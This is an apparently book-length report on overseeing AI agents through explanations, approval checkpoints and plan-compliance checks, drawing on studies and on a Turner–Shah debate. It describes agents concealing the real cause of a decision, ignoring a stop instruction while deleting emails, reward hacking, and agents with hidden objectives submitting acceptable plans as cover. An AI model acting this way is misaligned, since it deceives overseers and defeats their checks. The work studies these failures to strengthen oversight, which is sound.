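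The agent decided from the summary alone, but reading the summary wouldn't have revealed the real cause of the decision. Most of the statements in it were accurate, and the agent had conveyed nationality through which facts it stressed. Checking each claim in an explanation is therefore not enough. The nationality swap worked because the researchers already knew which cause to look for.

The experiment also shows how rewarding a better-looking explanation can fail. Under ordinary RL, the monitor's penalty changed what the agents wrote but not what determined their decisions. MONA avoided the problem by removing the later reward. The penalty gave the MONA agents no reason to be more open.

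A summary isn't quite the same as a requested explanation, and penalizing a forbidden word is different from rewarding clear writing. A direct test would be to train one group of agents with a reward for readable explanations and another without it, then compare how often each group's stated reasons survived a swap. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that applying such rewards to the model's own reasoning could do harm, because the model might learn to hide its intent. This is one reason they suggest having a separate model write the proof.

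### When to ask, what to reward and who checks

A company that wants explanations has to decide whether the overseer reads them before or after she scores the plan. If she reads them first, she can approve good ideas that she wouldn't have understood, but she may also approve bad ones because the explanation is persuasive. She could instead score the plan twice, before and after reading the explanation. If the narrow report gets 0.6 without the explanation and 0.75 with it, the company knows that the explanation raised the score and can check its claim before using the higher score. This takes more of her time, so the company might do it only for a sample of plans, or for plans that an explanation would move from rejection to approval.

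If the agent writes its reasons before choosing a plan, they can influence the choice, whereas reasons written afterwards may have had no part in it. But asking for reasons first doesn't guarantee a faithful account. The loan agent wrote its summary first and still left out the real cause.

The company must also decide whether the explanation can earn reward. The safest way to learn the agent's reasons is to ask for them after scoring the plan and keep the answer out of training. Training then doesn't reward the agent for a more persuasive answer, though the answer could still be wrong. Developers who monitor a model's written reasoning have a similar reason to keep it out of the reward. But an agent trained this way won't learn to explain unfamiliar plans well, and an overseer who scores those plans without an explanation may reject them.

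A separate model could argue for the plan, and the company could reward that model when its claims pass a check. This would give the overseer a readable argument without putting the same pressure on the agent's own explanation of its reasons. She should treat the argument as support for the plan, not as evidence of why the agent proposed it.

An engineer can judge well whether she can follow a plan, but checking the claims in its justification takes someone with access to the facts, such as an accountant who can compare the report with the invoices for every account. Asking the agent for the alternatives it rejected, with figures, gives that person specific claims to verify. Testing whether the justification is faithful takes someone who can rerun the agent many times under different conditions, because careful reading alone isn't enough.

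A model could do some of this checking, but its size relative to the agent matters. In the arithmetic experiments, training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they hadn't tuned the training for each size. A company that uses a copy of its agent to check the agent's explanations should therefore first test that copy on persuasive but faulty plans.

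## Reviewing plans in use and checking that they are followed

A company can require a deployed agent to get approval before carrying out a whole plan or individual actions. This protects the company only if the reviewer refuses bad requests and the agent keeps to what the reviewer approved. In recent experiments, both people and agents often failed to do this.

### What the reviewer sees and can change

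A checkpoint works only if the agent can't act until the reviewer answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only part of the model's input. A dependable checkpoint runs in separate software that blocks each command until someone approves it.

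Yan built software of this kind, which sits between an agent and its tools. A language model labels each tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and the software applies the user's rule for that consequence. In a test with simulated "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The model read only the general description of each tool, not the details of each command, so in the cloud-bill job, creating a machine would get the same label whether it was in the main account or a second one.

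A reviewer who approves a whole plan also needs to see how its steps depend on each other. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan as a diagram. Each box shows a subtask, the agent that will do it, and its inputs and outputs. Arrows connect each output to the boxes that use it. The reviewer can edit the diagram by hand or describe a change and let a language model redraw it. She can also run one subtask and look at its output before continuing.

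Thirteen people from an industry research lab used this display to repair faulty plans for answering questions such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. Each person repaired four plans with a basic editor and four with a fuller one, which could also rewrite a selected part of the plan and merge or split boxes automatically. They found editing the diagram less tiring with the fuller editor, but they reached the right answer in 33 of 52 tasks (63.5%) with it, compared with 37 of 52 (71.2%) with the basic one. This difference could easily be due to chance.

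Graders gave the finished plans one point for each of three essential steps, and the plans averaged 2.8 points with the fuller editor and 2.9 with the basic one. Yet about three in ten answers were wrong even with the basic editor, so a plan can contain every essential step and still fail when the agents carry it out. A company therefore has reason to check early results as well as the plan.

A reviewer who asks for a change then has to review the new plan. In a study by He and colleagues, a language model followed written instructions to repair 200 good plans that had been damaged in 1,150 ways. When the model rewrote the whole plan, the repaired arithmetic plans gave the right answer 84% of the time. But it also altered up to 2.7%, on average, of the steps it hadn't been asked to change, depending on the type of repair. When the model saw and rewrote only the selected part, the rest stayed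 the same, but accuracy fell to 54.5%, and to 12.8% when the plan had been missing a step. The planner in the prototype was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may do better. The software should still mark every difference between the old plan and the new one.

### How often people refuse requests outside the task

Yan compared three kinds of checkpoint in August 2026. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

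Participants in the first group decided on every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and sending ten to the participant. Participants in the third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

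| | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Out-of-task actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Out-of-task requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, Yan estimates that the standing rules blocked a share of out-of-task actions that was 20.1 percentage points lower than approving everything did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The estimated gap with automated review was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8), but it was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yan initially assigned people to groups at random but later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group, so the groups may have differed from the start.

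The automated reviewer sent all seven out-of-task actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. A better detector couldn't have helped, because the failures came from the human decisions. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds for those who were asked to approve every action, but they didn't refuse more often.

The standing rules performed badly mainly because people usually chose "ask", which left the decision for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 out-of-task actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. "Allow" and "never" rules covered 46 actions and blocked 31 of them, whereas people refused 66 of the 199 actions the software asked them about. But the people who chose "never" may have been more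 cautious to begin with, so this doesn't prove that making everyone choose "allow" or "never" would help.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Yan counts an action as out-of-task if the assignment didn't require it, even if the participant might welcome it. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32% for people who decided on every action, 40% with automated review and 61% with standing rules. The groups stay in the same order, and the remaining actions are harder to defend. In the standing-rules group, almost half of the people who had to decide whether the agent could announce publicly that they were travelling allowed it.

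The experiment can't show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, or differed from the other groups to begin with. All three groups reported a high level of control, so a company shouldn't treat users' confidence in a checkpoint as evidence that it works.

### Signs of habitual approval

A reviewer who answers hundreds of requests may start approving them without judging them. He et al. saw something similar in sessions of 70 to 171 minutes. Participants checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted outputs that merely looked plausible, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. Over the same period, participants also came to trust the automatic editing features more. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because the participants were experienced users who had said that they usually verify what language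 models tell them. But the evidence comes from watching 13 people, and the researchers don't report how much the checking declined.

Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, which is too short to show what happens over weeks. But the results weaken the case for simply sending people fewer requests and expecting them to judge each one more strictly. Participants with standing rules received far fewer requests than those who had to approve everything, yet they refused a smaller share of the bad ones.

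Companies can easily count how often their users approve requests, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether they approve out of habit. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 98%, while one who approves everything without reading it lets through all 20 harmful actions and has a rate only two points higher. With a more demanding agent, a careless reviewer who refused requests at random could even look strict.

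A company can measure whether a reviewer is falling into the habit of approving requests without checking them by adding test requests that she should refuse, and comparing how many she refuses in her first week and her tenth. The software has to block these actions even if she approves them. The test requests should resemble the real mistakes of the company's own agent, because a reviewer can learn to spot obvious tests and still approve everything else. Response times can help too, since nobody can check a five-step plan in two seconds.

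### Training an agent when to ask

An agent that could tell which decisions need a person would use less of the reviewer's time. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, train a separate policy to make this choice and leave the original agent unchanged. When the original agent proposes an action, the new policy chooses "play", to go ahead, or "ask". At the same time, a second policy representing the human chooses "trust" or "oversee". The proposal is examined only if the agent asks and the human oversees. The human can then accept it, replace it or shut the agent down. If the agent plays, the human can't intervene.

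In the main version, both policies receive the same reward. It subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action, a small cost for asking and a small cost for overseeing. In one experiment these were 50, 0.1 and 0.1. For an action that is certain to be unsafe, and that oversight is certain to correct, the rewards are as follows, leaving out a small charge for each step:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
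|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best result comes when the agent asks and the human oversees. But the top left cell is also stable, because neither side can improve the reward by changing alone. If the human never looks, asking lowers the reward by 0.1 and prevents nothing, so training discourages the agent from asking.

We can use the same numbers to calculate how often the human has to look for asking to increase the expected reward. If she oversees with probability q, asking changes the expected reward by 50q − 0.1, so asking increases the reward if she looks more than 0.2% of the time. If the action has only a 1% chance of being unsafe, the change is 0.5q − 0.1, and she has to look more than 20% of the time. So a careless reviewer could teach an agent not to ask about rare dangers, even when the penalty for a mistake is high. This result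 depends on both sides choosing at the same moment, but at an ordinary checkpoint the reviewer sees the request before she decides how closely to look.

Overman and Bayati prove that if at least one pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, one such pair does so with the least oversight. With that pair, neither side can reduce oversight by changing only its own policy without making the result unsafe. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this pair instead of the stable but unsafe one in the table.

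Another theorem covers games in which the two sides have different rewards. It applies when the value that each side expects has a shared part, Φ, and a separate part, U, that its own choices can't affect:

agent's value = Φ + U(human's policy)

human's value = Φ + U(agent's policy)

Suppose the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some situation. Its separate part hasn't changed, so Φ must have risen, and the human gains the same amount from Φ. If the human's separate part never falls when the agent asks less, the human can't be worse off. The theorem must therefore assume that people get no separate benefit from being asked, such as learning what the agent is doing.

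The guarantee also weakens quickly when the rewards differ slightly. If each side's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ at every step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 4. The human's value also includes only the harms the designers wrote into the reward. If they didn't classify hiding charges in a second account as unsafe, the agent could learn to do it without asking, and the theorem would still hold.

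The researchers first tested the method in a gridworld where lava had appeared on the agent's usual route. The human knew which moves were immediately dangerous but not how to reach the goal, so oversight replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the human and the agent each went from intervening about half the time to 28.2% of the time.

The next experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user hadn't specified for how long. A language model played the human, the designers had marked which points were risky, and oversight always made the next step safe. After training on 114 of these tasks, the agent's policy asked the human at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, and the human's policy chose to oversee at 99.8% of risky points and 2.7% of safe ones.

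Real reviewers are less reliable. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action still approved 40% of the out-of-task ones. If oversight prevented only 60% of unsafe actions, the reward in the bottom right cell would fall from −0.2 to −20.2. Asking would still be the better choice, but the agent would be far from safe. Overman and Bayati therefore show that two policies can learn where to direct a reviewer's attention, but not that the reviewer will prevent the harm.

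### How often agents follow a plan

Approving a plan achieves little if the agent then does something else. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts by programming agents to fix real software bugs. The standard plan told the agents to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and check the fix. The study tested four language models with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations that removed, added, reordered or repeated parts of it. The designers wrote these plans, so the study measures how well agents follow instructions rather than how well they follow plans they wrote themselves.

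The researchers score compliance from 0 to 1 by combining three fractions:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once. An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, because it skipped the other two planned phases, both tests. Order is the share of planned phases that the agent began in the right relative order. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that appear in the plan, the attempt or both, so it falls when the agent adds other kinds of work.

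Compliance varied widely between models. When the software repeated the standard plan every five steps, Devstral-small's compliance score averaged 0.92 on the bugs it fixed and 0.91 on the others. GPT-5 mini scored 0.75 and 0.77, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.71 and 0.42. The reminders helped every model fix more bugs. Average compliance fell by 13% on a harder set of bugs.

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more on the bugs they fixed than on the ones they didn't. DeepSeek-V3 showed no reliable difference. GPT-5 mini tended to comply slightly less on the bugs it fixed, though this could be chance. It often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so some of its departures from the plan were sensible.

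All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan, but each fixed some that it had failed to fix with one. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had required a reproduction test, and the agent had written a wrong one and then kept changing the code to pass it. An incomplete plan could also be worse than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote reproduction tests even when the researchers had removed that phase from the plan.

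*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary loop, choosing one action at a time with the plan in view. A program counted a plan as followed only if the agent carried out, in the right order, every step the program could check. The agent could take other actions in between. The ranges below cover three language models.

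| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household jobs (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Actions on websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| Longer website tasks (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The paper's abstract gives 22–45% for the first three sets of tasks, but its results include a model that followed only 12% of its plans for fixing bugs.

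The decline with length occurs partly because longer plans have more steps to miss. If an agent follows each step 85% of the time, independently, it completes a five-step plan in order 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time. Because a single skipped step was enough to fail the check, a low figure doesn't mean that agents ignored most of their plan.

People don't agree well on whether an agent followed a plan, either. Two people judged 100 of the household attempts, and their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each agreed with the program about as well as they agreed with each other. Liu and colleagues found agreement of 0.99 when people sorted single programming actions into broad phases. Reviewers can probably label what an agent did much more reliably than they can judge whether a long log matches a loosely worded plan.

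Oota and colleagues also tried software that controls how the agent carries out its plan. The most striking improvement was on the household jobs, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 48% of the time with the ordinary loop and 92% with a method that tries several plans and keeps the result that a judge likes best. This method gets extra attempts, so the gain isn't just from following a plan. Two other methods give a fairer idea. One keeps to a fixed plan, and the other revises the remaining steps after each result. These are the success rates for the same model:

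| Tasks | Ordinary loop | Fixed plan | Plan revised after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household jobs | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| Software bugs | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| Longer website tasks | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% |

Revising the plan worked better than keeping it fixed in all three rows, but the other two models fixed more bugs with a fixed plan. Stricter execution made DeepSeek worse at the longer website tasks. A company can't assume that either forcing an agent to follow its approved plan or letting it revise the plan will improve the results. The company may still choose a fixed plan because the reviewer then knows what she is approving.

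A plan that reads well also isn't much more likely to succeed. Another language model scored the household plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between these scores and success ranged from −0.06 to 0.18. Most of the average scores were above 2.4, which left little variation to correlate with success. The result still gives reviewers, like the automated judges of agents' records discussed earlier, a reason not to rely on a plan's text alone.

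### Comparing a log with the approved plan

Suppose an engineer approves the five-step cloud-bill plan with these limits: the report must cover every account, new machines must stay in the main account, the agent may move files but not delete them, and the contract may last at most one year. The company's tools record each command, because a summary by the agent could mislead her in the same way its explanations could.

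| Entry in the log | What she approved | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried three times before the report loaded every invoice | A complete report | Continue |
| The agent moved the old files before switching off idle servers | The same steps in the opposite order | Continue |
| The agent left two idle servers on because a quarterly job uses them | Switching off every server idle for thirty days | Continue and tell her |
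| The agent requests permission to delete backups because the cheaper storage is full | Moving files without deleting any | Wait for approval |
| The agent requests a second account because the main one has reached its limit on machines | New machines in the main account only | Wait for approval |
| The agent requests a three-year contract for a larger discount | A one-year contract | Wait for approval |

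The agent can adapt the plan without new approval if the change stays within her limits, is easy to reverse, doesn't affect any new account, person or kind of data, and doesn't weaken a check she relies on. Any other change needs new approval. The order of two steps usually doesn't matter, but it would if the agent removed the original files before confirming that the copies worked.

The second account may have an innocent explanation, since cloud companies limit the number of machines in an account. The engineer doesn't have to decide whether the agent meant to hide charges. The request should show her the old and new versions of this step side by side, so she can see, without searching the whole plan, that some machines would move outside the account she approved. She can then allow the change on condition that the report includes the new account.

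Software has to make this comparison before each command runs. If it only reads the log at the end of the day, it may find that the agent deleted the backups, but it can't restore them. A later review is still useful for finding changes that the software missed.

A general compliance score wouldn't do this job. Under the formula that Liu and colleagues use, an agent whose only change is to move the files before switching off the servers scores 4/5 for order and 0.93 for compliance. An agent that follows the planned order but puts the machines in a second account scores 1.00 for compliance if the program counts this as part of step 4, or 0.94 if it counts opening the account as an extra phase, which lowers fidelity to 5/6. Either way, the harmless change in order gets the lower score. The score measures how closely the agent kept to the phases, but the engineer needs to know what harm the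 change could do.

The agent should also ask for approval again if a fact behind the approval turns out to be false. If auditors still read the old files every week, moving them to slow storage is a bad idea even if the log matches the plan exactly. Small changes can also add up. An agent that extends the contract one month at a time never makes a large change, so the software should compare each request with the plan the engineer originally approved, not with the latest version.

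These rules reduce six possible interruptions to three requests and one notice, but they still depend on what the engineer does with the requests. Given Yan's results, a company shouldn't rely on the engineer to refuse the deletion of backups. It can prohibit the deletion with a "never" rule and save her attention for changes that could be reasonable, such as the second account. It can test the rest of the arrangement by adding some harmless changes and some that need approval to old logs. Two people should label these changes independently, and where they disagree, the approved limits probably need clearer wording.

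## Plans that conceal a hidden objective

An agent can submit a sound plan, follow it exactly and still have an aim that the plan leaves out. An aim here is whatever the agent's choices consistently work towards, whether or not the agent is aware of anything. Suppose the agent that cuts the company's cloud bill also tries to keep as much computing power as it can under its own control. Its plans may be excellent, because good work keeps it in use and earns it wider permissions. The engineer who approves them has nothing to object to until a job comes up in which the agent's aim conflicts with the company's.

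### Two routes to a misleading plan

Approval training may teach an agent to pursue approval itself. It then proposes whatever the engineer will rate highly, and misleads her whenever that would get a better rating. Alternatively, the agent may already have some other aim, perhaps from an earlier stage of training, and submit acceptable plans as cover. Both agents could submit the same five-line plan, but they would behave differently over time.

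| | Agent that pursues approval | Agent with another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Why it submits an acceptable plan | It works towards the rating | The rating keeps it trusted and in use |
| When its plans mislead | Whenever the overseer's mistakes would raise the rating | When an honest plan would get in the way of its aim |
| Effect of a more careful overseer | Misleading plans gain less | The agent may wait for a better opportunity |
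| Likely early sign | High ratings followed by poor results | Possibly none |

A company has a reasonable chance of noticing the first agent. If the agent's plans keep getting high ratings but turning out badly, the company can see the pattern by comparing ratings with results, as long as it measures results that the agent can't distort. The second agent may not show this pattern, because it has a reason to do ordinary jobs well. A long history of good results is therefore about as likely from this agent as from an honest one.

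### What MONA removes and what it leaves

MONA only partly blocks the first route. The agent no longer gains by winning the overseer's trust early so that she rates a later step generously, but it can still gain by misleading her about the step she is rating now.

Farquhar and colleagues write that even if the agent "knows" how to carry out an undetectable hack, it won't "choose" to prepare one, because it doesn't "care" about the reward for a future action. The quotation marks, which are theirs, matter because this indifference is a property of the training objective, and a network trained on it may or may not acquire it.

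The second route depends on this gap. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", it may pursue hacks that its RL training never directly encouraged. Suppose that earlier training left the cloud-bill agent strongly inclined to finish whatever it starts. It might write the narrow report in step 1 because it expects an impressive saving to stop the managers from cancelling the project. MONA training didn't reward it for thinking ahead in this way, but the agent already had the inclination when that training began. Steven Byrnes worries that step-by-step approval could itself reinforce preferences about the distant future, which would have the same result.

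MONA does put some pressure on such an agent. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a strategy the overseer can't follow will probably lose some reward, which approval doesn't make up for. The narrow report also scores lower than the complete one, so training discourages it whatever the agent's reason for writing it. This may explain why the network that had already learned to block the camera could unlearn the habit under MONA. It kept blocking the camera during training, and each detour lowered its score.

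If an agent with a hidden objective behaves during training exactly as an honest agent would, it gets the same rewards, so the rewards can't select for one over the other. This is true of MONA, ordinary RL and any other method that learns only from scores of behaviour. Whether the hidden objective survives will depend on details of training that the overseer's ratings don't control.

### Turner's argument about agents aimed at evaluations

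Before MONA existed, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that the first route leads to disaster precisely when training achieves what its designers wanted. His argument applies to any agent motivated to get high evaluations of its plans, including Christiano's approval-directed agents if they choose among many complex actions.

Turner gives the example of an AI meant to make diamonds. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The designers try to give the actor the single goal of finding the plan with the highest estimate. If they succeed, making diamonds is not one of the actor's goals. Some plans might produce few diamonds but exploit a mistake in the grader. If such a plan would get a higher estimate than any plan that really makes diamonds, the actor will choose it over them, and a more capable actor is more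 likely to find it.

He illustrates the difference with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard. The other cares only about doing what his mother would judge as hard work. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without noticing it she thinks better of plans that involve spending time near him. The second child learns this and spends a little less time studying and more time near the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds more mistakes in her judgment, and eventually his best plan has nothing to do with school. The first child could exploit the same mistakes but has no reason to look for them.

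This can happen without anyone tampering with the grader. Even if plans were graded by a purely hypothetical standard, such as the rating Einstein would give after thinking for a while, the actor would still look for plans that he would overrate.

Turner argues that judging a plan stops being easier than devising one when the planner knows how the judge decides and is trying to get a high score. This challenges the hope behind plan approval. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates and are not based on experiments.

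He considers several repairs and rejects them. Designers could tell the actor to settle for any plan that scores above a high threshold, but one picked at random from these plans could still be harmful. They could cap the score at 1, but many bad plans would probably reach the cap too. They could penalise the actor for thinking about the grader's weaknesses, but they would need a way to read its thoughts, and whatever read them could have weaknesses too.

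Turner does accept that a grader is secure if it gives full marks to a single plan that people have already worked out in detail and zero to everything else, because this leaves nothing to exploit. A company could approve routine work this way, by checking that each command matches a known script. But companies usually want a capable agent to achieve things their own staff couldn't have planned, and this method doesn't protect them in those cases.

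Part of the problem is statistical. Anyone who picks the highest-rated of several options tends to pick one they have overrated, which is called the optimizer's curse. As an invented example, suppose all the plans for a job are equally good and the engineer's ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-rated of three plans will on average be overrated by about 0.04, the highest-rated of a thousand by 0.16, and the highest-rated of a million by 0.24. With errors like these, overrating grows only slowly as the search widens. Turner's argument depends on a different kind of error, where the grader is badly wrong about a few unusual plans. A thorough search will find those plans, and a single bad plan rated above the rest will be chosen.

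### Shah's reply

Turner proposes building agents like the first child, who cares about the work itself. His rough method is to take a pretrained model and reward it when it actually collects diamonds, so that it develops decision-making habits that favour making diamonds. Such an agent, if it could reflect on its own thinking, would try to avoid being fooled about diamonds because it would end up with fewer of them.

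Rohin Shah, later the senior author on the MONA project, disagreed with the recommendation in the discussion of Turner's essays. He considers the danger real but thinks it affects Turner's alternative too. In nearly every proposal he finds promising, people supply information about what is good, and this information influences which plans the AI carries out. If the process goes slightly wrong, strong selection favours plans that are good by a slightly wrong standard. An agent aimed at evaluations might trick the evaluator, while an agent with values of its own might have learned the wrong values in training. Shah objects that Turner describes the first danger at length but never compares it with the second.

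He invents a third child who almost has the right values. The child cares about challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Something similar could happen with an AI that is meant to value diamonds. If the AI holds a picture of diamonds up to its camera and the trainers reward it because they think the diamonds are real, they are training it to produce pictures. If they reward it while it is thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the world with clear quartz. So the trainers have to understand what they are rewarding in either case.

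Shah also argues that considering only a few plans does not make an agent safe. The risk also depends on how the agent generates those plans. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one plan in a thousand would fool the engineer. An agent that draws three plans at random has a 0.3% chance of finding at least one that would fool her, and an agent that draws a thousand has a 63% chance. But if earlier training has shaped the agent so that one in five of the plans it thinks of would fool her, an agent that considers only three has a 49% chance.

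Turner answered that agents with values of their own don't need perfect values. A student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning would probably both do well at school. But if an agent searches for the plan with the highest evaluation, a single badly overrated plan can ruin the outcome. Shah replied that he was worried about values aimed at the wrong thing, such as pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds, rather than small gaps in otherwise good values. A capable agent would pursue the wrong thing just as effectively. He added that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the agent it evaluates can't exploit its errors.

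Another participant suggested that people's judgements may already differ from what they really want, and that aiming an agent at evaluations adds a second gap because the agent then cares about the judgements instead of the things judged. Shah said that two gaps aren't necessarily worse than one, because their size matters. He thought that the tools for closing them are largely the same, and that guiding an agent by evaluations has an advantage because nobody has to specify the right values beforehand.

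He also thinks Turner imagines an unnecessarily weak evaluator that sees only the finished plan. Given a plan to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, an evaluator can't judge it without knowing what the sequence is for, though the agent that wrote the plan probably does. A better evaluator would also see the reasoning behind the plan, or even the model's whole training history. It would judge by what it believes now rather than what it expects to believe later. Suppose an agent plans to study the evaluator's software until it finds an arithmetic error that makes the score infinite. An evaluator that predicts its own future score would rate this plan extremely well, but one that checks whether the plan makes any diamonds would reject it. Filan's story of the chemical that makes its overseer approve of it has the same structure, so the same rule would help there.

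Shah is right that Turner's argument can't settle which kind of agent to build, because it covers only one of them. But Turner has identified a real difference: an agent that aims for good evaluations always has a reason to look for its evaluators' mistakes, while an agent with slightly wrong values has no general reason to, though it may do harm where its values are wrong. How much this matters depends on how close training can get to the right values, and the discussion contains no measurements of that.

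### Which premises hold for a model trained on approval

Turner's argument concerns what an agent pursues after training. He explicitly excludes using a grader to hand out rewards, and he says that using one to teach an actor to care about diamonds isn't what he was criticising. In his view, rewards strengthen whatever patterns of thought led to them, so the resulting network may pursue high rewards or something else that happened to earn them. Training a model on approval therefore doesn't by itself make it the kind of agent his argument describes.

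Turner and Shah agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Shah expects that most AI systems in the near to medium term will have direct goals, like the child who cares about work, even if developers train them with elaborate oversight. Turner expects the same of agents trained this way and is glad of it. If they are right, approval training will rarely produce an agent whose only aim is approval. More often, the agent will have aims of its own, which may be close to what the overseer wanted or different from it. If they are different and the agent can tell, it has a reason to submit acceptable plans to hide them.

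The argument also assumes a wide search. A language-model agent usually writes only one or a few plans when it gets a job. But training is also a search, because the algorithm tries many plans and makes the highly rated ones more common. If an overseer rates 100,000 plans during training and one in a thousand fools her, about 100 plans get a score they don't deserve, and each of those scores makes similar plans more likely. A model can learn to mislead this way without the motive that Turner describes. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary approval training made a model's wrong answers more convincing, which fits this explanation.

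A learned habit and a motive produce different behavior in new situations. If a new reviewer ignores reassuring notes, a model that has only learned to add them to its reports will keep adding them, while a model that pursues approval will try something else. A company could test for this by changing the reviewer's known preferences and checking how quickly the agent's plans change without further training. Quick changes would still be weak evidence of a bad motive, since an honest assistant should also write differently for different readers. The company would need to check whether the plans actually get better for the new reviewer or only look better to her.

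The agent's freedom in each step affects the next premise. Turner concedes that the problem should be fairly mild if the agent has only a small set of actions, and that it becomes serious once an action can be something like three paragraphs of English. It should therefore be mild for the Camera Dropbox agent, which chooses among four moves, and more serious for an agent that submits a whole plan with a written justification. This gives designers who use MONA another reason to keep the steps small.

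Finally, an overseer who gives approval rewards only needs good judgment about the plans that come up during training. A reviewer at an approval checkpoint has to judge every plan the agent submits for as long as the company uses the agent, including plans from later, more capable versions. Turner's argument therefore applies most strongly to an agent that really does pursue approval and needs it from a human reviewer every day. Shah answers that a good evaluator would refuse any plan that made the agent much more capable without also improving the evaluator. The reviewer could apply this rule only if she recognised such plans, and in Yan's experiment people approved many requests that were much easier to recognise as going too far.

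### How little approval reveals about hidden objectives

If the second route is harder to detect, a company will want to know how much an approved plan should reassure it. In an illustrative example, 1% of 100,000 agents have a hidden objective. The reviewer approves 90% of the plans from honest agents and 85% of the plans that conceal a hidden objective. The company then runs an independent test that catches 80% of the concealing agents and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

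| | With a hidden objective | Honest | Share with a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Plan approved | 850 | 89,100 | 0.94% |
| Plan approved and test passed | 170 | 84,645 | 0.20% |

Approval hardly changes the probability that a plan conceals a hidden objective, because the reviewer approves concealing and honest plans at nearly the same rate. For approval to be more informative, she has to refuse concealing plans more often than honest ones, not just refuse more of both. An agent that chooses its plans to get them approved will tend to keep the difference between the two refusal rates small.

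The difference can disappear or reverse. If the agent has no reason to act on its hidden objective in the current job, it can submit the same plan as an honest agent, and the probability stays at 1%. If concealing plans are unusually persuasive and pass 95% of the time, approval raises the probability to just over 1%.

Several approvals in a row are somewhat more informative than one. If each plan passed or failed independently at the original rates, an agent that got ten plans approved would have about a 0.57% chance of having a hidden objective. But only 35% of honest agents would pass all ten, so a company that required this would reject most of its honest agents. The results may well not be independent either, since a reviewer who overlooks something in the first plan will probably overlook it in the other nine.

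The test does much better because it flags concealing agents at a much higher rate than honest ones. Even so, it flags 680 concealing agents and 4,455 honest ones, so only about 13% of the flagged agents have a hidden objective. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate an agent, but not enough to conclude that it has been deceiving anyone.

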